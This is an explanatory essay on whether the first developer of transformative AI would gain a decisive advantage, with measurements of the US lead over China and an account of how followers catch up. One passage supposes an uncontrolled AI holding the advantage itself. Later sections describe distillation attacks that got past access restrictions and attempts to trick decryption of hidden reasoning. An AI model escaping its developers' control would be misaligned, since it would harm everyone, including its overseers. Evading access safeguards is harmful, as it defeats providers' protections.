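# Whether the first developer of transformative AI would gain a decisive advantage

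## What a decisive advantage is and why the case for racing depends on it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources so large that its holder could dominate the world. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the first developer of transformative AI would gain one. The usual case for building advanced AI as fast as possible assumes that it would. If the first developer wins permanently, coming second is a permanent loss, and a government can justify taking serious risks to avoid it. Those risks are harder to justify if coming first brings only a temporary lead, such as eight months of better products.

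### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition is based on effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans do. A system could meet one definition but not the other. An AGI too expensive to run widely might take years to transform anything, and a narrower system that automated most scientific research might be transformative while failing at much ordinary office work. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest".

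Bostrom also coined the term "decisive strategic advantage". Mateusz, who critiqued the racing argument on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition: "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable [their holder] to achieve complete world domination".

This is a demanding standard. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to the holder's situation, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might conquer nothing today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a dominant power might have to be safe from every present and future attack. Mateusz makes a similar point with recent wars. The United States was stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq by every measure and still failed to get the governments it wanted.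 He also cites the islanders of North Sentinel in the Bay of Bengal, who have driven off outsiders with stone-age weapons. The wars are decent evidence that superior force does not secure political control with the effort the stronger side is willing to make. The island is weaker evidence, as Mateusz partly concedes, because no industrial country would gain much by subduing it. Neither example covers a leader who would settle for disarming its rival and then withdrawing.

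### Four prizes

Racing arguments often slide between four prizes that differ a lot in size.

The smallest kind of advantage is a temporary first-mover advantage, a benefit from arriving first that may not last. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later. A four-month lead brings money and prestige, but it ends when a competitor catches up.

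Lasting market dominance means one company keeps most of the customers and profits even after rivals can offer a comparable product. To do that, the company needs both a good model and something that keeps customers from switching, such as network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

Economic dominance belongs to countries or blocs. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February 2026 report from the research organisation RAND, names and models this kind of dominance. A country has a decisive economic advantage when AI capability, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another, so that its early lead keeps growing and the follower cannot catch up. RAND describes falling behind at that point as "essentially permanent". The report aims to distinguish this condition from a mere head start, because a government that confuses the two may overreact to a lead that would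 have faded anyway, or fail to respond to one that would have lasted.

Military dominance is the ability to defeat or disarm any rival with losses the leader will accept. It is the kind of advantage closest to Bostrom's definition, although a large enough economic lead might eventually produce it. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader could make a military lead permanent only by conquering the competitor, by destroying its ability to do AI research and then watching it forever, or by threatening annihilation credibly enough to force submission. The leader would therefore have to choose to do one of these things for its lead to last.

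The White House conflated several of these prizes in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Arbel and Tokson quote the opening, where the administration describes a race for "global dominance" and promises that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Setting standards is a familiar commercial advantage, and evidence that a country would gain it is not evidence that the country would achieve global dominance.

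### Who would hold the prize

"America must win" usually means that an American company builds the system and the American government ends up stronger. This adds a step to the argument, from the company's advantage to the government's, because the two are separate and have different powers.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, examines how an AGI project could become a world government. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whom it obeys, and by default the people who govern the project would have final control over it and the systems it builds. If their technology then got far enough ahead of everyone else's, they would in effect be a world government. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government starts with much more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over (or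 threaten to) once the danger is clear. A single government has no higher authority over it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed for chipmaking until they got access to the model. A coalition of governments would be the hardest to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong adversaries outside.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more worried about companies. In a January 2026 essay he called AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, he cited the East India Company as a firm that took on the qualities of a state, and wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full charge of AI. He would prefer a coalition of democracies to hold the advantage.

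The last candidate is the AI, which would hold the advantage if its developer could not control it. The country that came first would then lose along with everyone else.

### The premise as a chain

Spelled out, the claim that the first developer would gain a decisive advantage contains five claims:

1. Someone is ahead when AI reaches the level that matters.
2. The lead lasts, or grows.
3. Rivals cannot copy the system, whether by imitating it, hiring its makers or stealing it.
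4. The leader converts better AI into dominance before rivals catch up.
5. The winner controls the system it built.

All five have to hold. Somebody who gave each an 80 percent chance, and thought them independent, would put the premise at about 33 percent. But they are not independent. Very fast progress at the end would help the leader turn a short lead into dominance, but it would also leave less time to check that the system does what its makers want. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the premise fails because there would be too little time for this. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote in December that getting the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

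Mateusz divides the argument differently, into four theses: an AI that could give a superpower a decisive advantage is possible, it would be good for the United States to have it first, the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and racing for it is the best bet even after rivals react. He observes that people usually argue about the last and assume the others. The chain above mostly spells out the third thesis. A reader who accepts every link still has to ask how China would respond if the United States raced, and whether an American advantage would be good for anyone else.

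### Lead time and conversion time

A leader in transformative AI can gain a decisive advantage only if its lead time exceeds its conversion time. Lead time is how long rivals need to reach the leader's present level. Conversion time is how long the leader needs to turn better AI into a position that rivals cannot reverse.

Whether a lead is long enough to be decisive depends on how quickly the leader can build what its AI designs. Suppose a developer trains a system in January that can design a missile defence no existing arsenal could get through, and its nearest rival trains an equally good system nine months later, in October. If designing, building and deploying the interceptors takes three years, the lead is too short. The rival can start in October on its own interceptors, or on missiles that can beat the leader's, and has more than two years to work before the leader's defence is ready.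 If robot factories cut the job to six months, the same lead is long enough, because the defence is ready three months before the rival has its system.

A nine-month lead is realistic today. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story on WPXI. But a decisive advantage depends on the lead when AI becomes good enough to secure dominance, and that lead may be longer or shorter.

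The capability gap, meaning how much better the leader's systems are than the rival's at a given moment, can grow while lead time stays fixed. If the useful output of AI systems doubles every four and a half months, a nine-month lead makes the leader's systems four times as productive as the rival's. If progress speeds up for everyone until output doubles every month, the same lead makes them 512 times as productive, though the rival still reaches each level nine months later. This effect accounts for most of the interest in recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better). Even if recursive self-improvement doesn't lengthen the lead, it could make the gap so wide that conversion becomes quick.

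The test needs care when applied to an economic advantage, because a rival can match the leader's models and still be behind. A newsletter post by the RAND report's author, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, points out that efficiency gains which close a gap in capability do not necessarily close the gap in deployment, and certainly do not close the one in infrastructure. The relevant lead time here is therefore how long the rival would need to match the leader's data centres and its use of AI across the economy, which could be much longer than it needs to match a model. A rival might also sabotage or attack the leader while the leader is still converting its lead into a decisive advantage.

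### Who asserts the premise

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did as much as anyone to spread the idea that the first developer would gain a decisive advantage. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", even against a nuclear-armed state. He thought a lead of one to three years could be enough, or perhaps "mere months" in a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI improves itself strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating. But he expected China to steal the key algorithms, and possibly a finished model, unless American labs improved their security very soon. His claim therefore depends on the labs protecting their work, which he thought they were failing to do.

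Amodei has been more tentative about how long a lead would last. In January 2025 he wrote that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a while be alone in having the best models. Because AI can help make smarter AI, he saw "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). By June 2026 he was calling AI the likely "dominant source of military and economic power for any nation", and comparing a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

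Three years is three to six times the lead Amodei says the United States usually has over China, so the comparison applies to today's contest only if progress accelerates so much that several months matter as much as years do now. He thinks something like this has begun. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry, and concluded that developers should slow down. But he does not want the slowdown to let China overtake, so he also calls for chip controls and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His newest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, keeps both positions. It says "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", while conceding that a company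 that stays ahead also accelerates the field.

American officials put fewer conditions on the case for racing. In the Action Plan, the White House compared AI to the space race and called winning imperative. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson also quote, said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. His comparison holds only if losing the race is very bad and hard to undo. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump turned down Amodei's proposal in September 2026 with "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked the proposal as a bid to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". It is much less clear whether Beijing wants a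 decisive advantage for itself. Writing in early 2025, Mateusz found no plain statement from the Communist Party either way, but a good deal of interest in particular applications of AI.

### Who disputes it

Arbel and Tokson made the fullest case against the premise in May 2026. Their argument is based on diffusion, the spread of knowledge and technology from the leader to others by any route. Competitors read published papers, hire researchers, and train their own models on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Sometimes they only need to see that something can be done. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but the release showed everyone which approach worked. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up its competitors too. In commerce, they see few of the network effects that would keep customers with whoever came first. They think an American lead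 in AI is worth having, but that its costs and benefits should be weighed like those of a lead in any other globally competitive industry.

They allow for exceptions. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, have lasted decades because both technologies depend on factories, capital and unwritten know-how. But they argue that AI advances spread more easily. That seems right for algorithms, but much less so for the data centres that run them.

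They expect recursive self-improvement to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, so that rivals catch up soon after starting the same cycle. This forecast concerns systems nobody has built yet, and the o1 episode cannot settle it. They grant that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", though they doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Their main objection here is instead that building superintelligence before anyone can align it would be reckless. Someone could fully accept this objection about control and still believe that the first controllable superintelligence would be decisive.

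Other recent critics question whether a better model would bring actual power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked which capabilities the leader is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics are left out. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to override all of those factors. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), at RAND, treats the contest as partly a long-term competition to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that view, a country could have the best models for years and still do worse than a more careful rival.

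Which camp people belong to does not fully determine whether they want to race. Lifland takes the danger of losing to China seriously, but he would first pause AI research and try very hard for a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development "as slowly as possible without losing".

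## How far ahead the leading developer is today

Amodei's figure of six to twelve months is one executive's estimate, but several organisations have tried to measure the lead by testing models. They measure three leads, which people often confuse: the top company's lead over the next closed developer, closed models' lead over open-weight ones (which anyone can download), and the United States' lead over China. The lead between companies is the shortest of the three.

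### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, an evaluator takes the follower's test score and counts the time since the frontier (the best model available at the time) first reached that score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model had about the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag was therefore 64 days at Kimi's release, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score in the intervening 29 days.

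This method measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. That can be very different from the lead time, which is how long the leader's current level will remain unmatched. Raschka's figures imply that Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, came out on 9 June and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was better. Unless another open-weight model matched Fable 5 sooner, its lead lasted 148 days, or about five months. Yet the lag on the day Kimi came out was two months, because a follower can pass several old levels at once and the method counts only from the most recent.

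scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both quantities in July for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Looking backwards, Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models from February and March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Anthropic had launched a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, but this had no effect on the figure. It would have had none if Mythos Preview had been twice as good, because Kimi K3 had not reached it. To look forwards, scaling01 extended the trend lines of Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, until they met Mythos Preview's estimated score. They met it in late December, between eight and nine months after the launch. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months. These forecasts assume steady progress and depend on an estimated score, so they are much shakier than the backward figures,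 but they address the question that matters for a decisive advantage.

Both versions see only released models, so they miss anything a company has built and kept to itself.

### One company's lead over the next

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place on the index for about a year from March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at a little over three months. The top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

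The seven-week figure is for how long a model stays in first place, which can differ from how long its developer leads. A company that replaces its own top model is still ahead, and a new leader may be better by too little to matter. In the scores Epoch AI published in late May 2026, OpenAI's best model had 159 points, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the three points between OpenAI and Anthropic were worth two or three months of progress. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had no score on the index, but scaling01 put it at about 161, which would have moved Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI.

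If a company built transformative AI under today's conditions, its nearest rival would probably be another American company a few months behind at most, which would leave the leader very little time to turn its lead into a decisive advantage.

### Closed models over open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it found a gap of four months, or 8 points, for the year so far. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date when the frontier was not clearly better.

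The estimated lag depends on when an open-weight model counts as level with an older frontier model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the two models as level if the open-weight one came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This rule favors the open-weight model. When Epoch instead required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The gap in points also suggests the longer figure, since 8 points at 14 points a year is about seven months.

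The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking skills, which indicates how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The low end comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. With five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The high end comes from attacks on simulated networks, including a corporate one that requires 32 steps to break and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older.

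AISI gives the second result less weight because it has only a few such networks and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It also warns that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps it has recorded.

Later tests gave figures at the upper end of this range. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. In October it put them six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, where Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

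Most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. On 3 December, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, about three months further behind than Kimi. Recent estimates of the open-weight lag therefore largely measure China's lag too.

### The United States over China

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This is longer than the lag Epoch finds for open-weight models, probably in part because American companies such as Meta made some of the best open-weight models in earlier years. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the Chinese lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated six to seven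 months and suggested adding two more for models that American companies hold back. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from Epoch's figure, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

The US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, it borrowed a method for marking exams. Each model gets an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the problem is

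p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each problem's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all the results, giving each field equal weight. A model has an even chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given problem were more than ten times as high. A model that lags by eight months can therefore be much less capable.

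CAISI's next test found a shorter lag. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December. On hacking alone, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February.

### Why the figures disagree

Followers tend to look better on public tests. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro matching American models that were two months old, while CAISI found that it matched models that were eight months old. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were not public, and on one of these, a software task, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 90 and 96. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers tune their models harder to public benchmarks. But whether a test is public cannot fully explain the difference in results,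 because CAISI's hacking benchmark uses problems from a public platform and shows a similarly wide gap, 32 percent against 71. Easy tests also hide differences, since every good model scores near the top.

The size of the measured gap depends just as much on the choice of tasks. Kimi K3 topped the coding leaderboard run by the testing site Arena within hours of its launch in July, which NDTV reported as a first for a Chinese model. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind an OpenAI model from seven months earlier. scaling01 calculated that K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general index that gives more than half its weight to coding and to tasks where the model acts as an agent. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's general index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark.

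Reports that give the gap in percent are the least useful, because a percentage depends on the scale and doesn't measure how many months the follower needs to catch up. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent. The effect of the scale is visible in two indexes that Artificial Analysis publishes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 28 percent below Claude Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index in late November, and 8 percent below it on the Progress Index that Raschka used a week later.

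The way a model is run can also distort a comparison. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, where a mistake in the set-up would have made them look worse than they are. As a check, it reproduced the developers' published scores on some benchmarks. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. It also ran the American models in that test with some safeguards off, so it measured abilities that ordinary customers cannot fully use. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

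Evaluators may also want a particular answer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and notes that Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap where CAISI shows a growing one. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI is part of the US government. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reported a finding in DeepSeek's favor, that its model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks in its own report, and China Daily is a state newspaper, so both sources deserve at least as much suspicion as CAISI.

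Nearly all of this evidence fits an American lead of four to eight months on released models, and seven months is a reasonable single guess. Most of the shorter estimates come from public tests, from Epoch's generous rule, or from measuring on the day a Chinese model came out, all of which tend to understate the lead. Hosting problems and weak effort by the tester tend to overstate it, but probably by less. Chinese developers will probably take somewhat longer to match today's best American models than they took to match earlier ones.

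### Whether the gap is widening

The argument for a widening gap got more attention in late November 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind after tighter American rules on renting out chips and new defences against distillation. The nine-month figure is a projection of what these measures might do, starting from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

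The article cites one current measurement, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. That is a big gap, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the preceding weeks, and the new ones pushed Chinese models down slightly. Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch for a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and an Anthropic model. This appears to be Epoch's October figure for cyber tasks, which is weak evidence about other abilities.

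Raschka's count, made a week later, suggests instead that the gap is shrinking. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64. These are release-day lags on a public index, so they make followers look closer than they are, but the bias is the same for all three models and the figures should still reveal a trend.

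The other series do not show clearly whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over only five months. The gap in points rose from 7 to 8, with a margin of error from 7 to 11. AISI found that the lag on hacking shrank up to July. Epoch's October figure for hacking is nearer the top of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests, so comparing the two is not good evidence that the trend has reversed. Even the long-run direction depends on the index. When scaling01 extended the national trends in July, the projection had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on Epoch's index.

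There is no good evidence yet of a lasting trend toward the lag growing or shrinking. It shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one does. If the new restrictions are working, the first sign may be longer waits between Chinese releases. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has already delayed its planned releases for lack of advanced chips.

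## How followers catch up, and what slows them

Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the leaders because much of what the leaders learn reaches them through publications, products on sale and people who talk. To lengthen its lead, a leader has to close these routes or deprive its rivals of the chips they need to use what they learn.

### How DeepSeek reproduced o1

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released an ordinary language model, V3, in December and turned it into a reasoning model, R1, by January 2025.

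Its first attempt was called R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now also covers R1, explains that DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human-written examples of reasoning. It set problems whose answers a program could check, by comparing them with a known solution or by running the code, and rewarded the model for being right and for using the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, which DeepSeek had developed before o1 came out, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares them with each other. If answer i earns reward r_i, its score is

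A_i = (r_i − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. The developer needs a way to check answers, but it doesn't need a better model to imitate.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, reports that R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and added other kinds of writing to make about 800,000 training examples. A final round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely to cause harm.

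DeepSeek certainly learned from o1 that this line of research worked, but it had to find a working recipe by itself. It is disputed whether DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating soon after R1's release, and in February 2026 OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free ride" on American labs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and collected outputs automatically. Even if this is true, it doesn't show how much those outputs contributed to R1. R1-Zero is fairly good evidence that the central ability could emerge without them, although V3 might already have learned something from OpenAI's text.

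DeepSeek depended more clearly on American hardware. The Straits Times reports that V3 took 2.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia could legally sell to China for a few months in 2023. It also reports that Nvidia's engineers helped improve R1. There is less evidence that DeepSeek relied on veterans of American labs. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek*, citing Chinese coverage, that the company preferred recruits with no more than five years' experience.

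DeepSeek then published the recipe and the weights. Any developer that had failed to work out OpenAI's method could now read a working alternative.

### Why repeating a result costs less

The first developer pays for its failures as well as its success. Suppose it tries twenty approaches at $10 million each and one works. A rival that knows which one worked can spend $10 million instead of $200 million. If the rival knows only the general direction, as DeepSeek did, it might need to try five approaches, which would still save three quarters of the money. It can also raise that money more easily, because investors already know that the goal is achievable.

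Later developers also have better algorithms, and two estimates differ on how much this helps. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with wide uncertainty. The same month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Epoch's figure is an overall rate of algorithmic progress, while MIRI's is for catch-up, meaning how much less computing power later developers need for a level somebody has already reached. A catch-up figure should be higher because it includes reductions from distillation and from knowing what worked. It is the better guide to followers, but it doesn't measure how quickly the leader can reach new levels.

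The two estimates imply quite different leads. If the computing power required falls by a factor r each year, a follower with 1/k of the leader's computing power can match the leader's present model after

t = ln k / ln r years

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power, that is 15 months at Epoch's rate, 10 months at MIRI's lower figure and just under 7 at its higher one. The follower would take less time if it also added chips. Seven months is about the American lead over China, but the match is weak support for MIRI's higher figure because outsiders don't know how much computing power most of the two countries' models took.

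The American labs' extra resources have given them a smaller lead than many people expected. Lambert (2026) wonders in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* whether this is because performance rises with the logarithm of computing power, so that each tenfold increase yields a similar improvement. Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, had expected a wider gap.

### Papers, people and open weights

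Followers can learn a method as soon as a paper describing it is published, though they still have to make it work. Leading American labs can keep methods from them by publishing less, as OpenAI did with o1, but they can't sell a product while hiding that it works. Chinese labs openly build on one another's innovations, and Lambert thinks this spreads breakthroughs faster than anything Silicon Valley has. A secret that one of them learns may therefore soon reach the others.

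Employees know things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, and they can pass this on without changing jobs. Lambert describes an accepted exchange of favours in Silicon Valley, where people tell friends the latest technical secrets of their models. This is one likely reason American companies are closer to each other in AI development than China is to them. Employers can limit what each person knows, but California will not enforce most contracts that forbid staff from joining a competitor. China may be trying to stop its own companies' secrets from leaking. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* mentions reports of travel restrictions on DeepSeek executives.

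Open weights give followers a finished model to run, modify and train further, though usually without the original training data. Because the best American models are closed, followers elsewhere now mostly get Chinese models this way. In September 2025, 63 percent of new fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular purpose) on the sharing site Hugging Face were built on Chinese models, according to a Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder. Open weights do little to help China catch the American frontier directly, but they let Chinese labs start from each other's best work. This route would close if developers stopped publishing their weights. The Stanford researchers warn that Beijing might one day restrict open models, and Tom's Hardware notes that Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 closed.

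Followers sometimes catch up by having the same idea independently. In late November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 and said a new design let its 750 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) perform like two or three trillion, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. Moonshot likewise credits Kimi K3's gains to changes in architecture. Companies accused of copying have a reason to make such claims, but a shortage of chips also gives them a strong reason to look for more efficient designs. A leader can't prevent independent discovery, though it can make a rival's experiments harder to run.

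### Distillation from a product on sale

Distillation can start on the day a model goes on sale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during this, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

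The numbers have since grown a lot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes about 190 million exchanges to five Chinese companies, more than 151 million of them to Alibaba. The companies' totals can't be compared directly because they cover different periods. Alibaba's total covers May to July, while DeepSeek's 12 million exchanges took place over 14 days, at about half Alibaba's daily rate.

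The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the copier learned. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for computing power. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that distillation can put selected skills into smaller, cheaper systems. Lambert thinks it probably explains much of the catch-up so far but matters less as reinforcement learning grows, because models then learn more from their own attempts than from a teacher. Anthropic disagrees, and says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since it sells the model in question and supports chip controls.

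Lambert's distinction is also less clear in practice. Anthropic says that Z.ai had Claude write training tasks and grade answers from Z.ai's own models. A developer doing reinforcement learning needs both, so a strong American model can speed up that kind of training too.

The dispute over distillation is about permission. Amazon has certain rights to distil Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs*. Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot denies that distillation accounts for Kimi K3's performance.

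American developers have responded mainly by hiding their models' reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for a copier because they show how the model reached its answer. Google quickly went from showing Gemini's reasoning to hiding it, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says this was probably for the same reason. Anthropic sends customers Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form, and its *Preserved thinking* describes new checks that make it harder to trick the system into decrypting it. The company also runs automatic filters and bans suspicious accounts.

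Anthropic announced on 12 October that these measures had left copiers with 90 to 99 percent less reasoning data, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Nobody outside the company has checked the figure, and Anthropic concedes that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic says the defences also cost it trillions of tokens (the units of text it bills for) in paid traffic, and some honest developers have had to rewrite their software.

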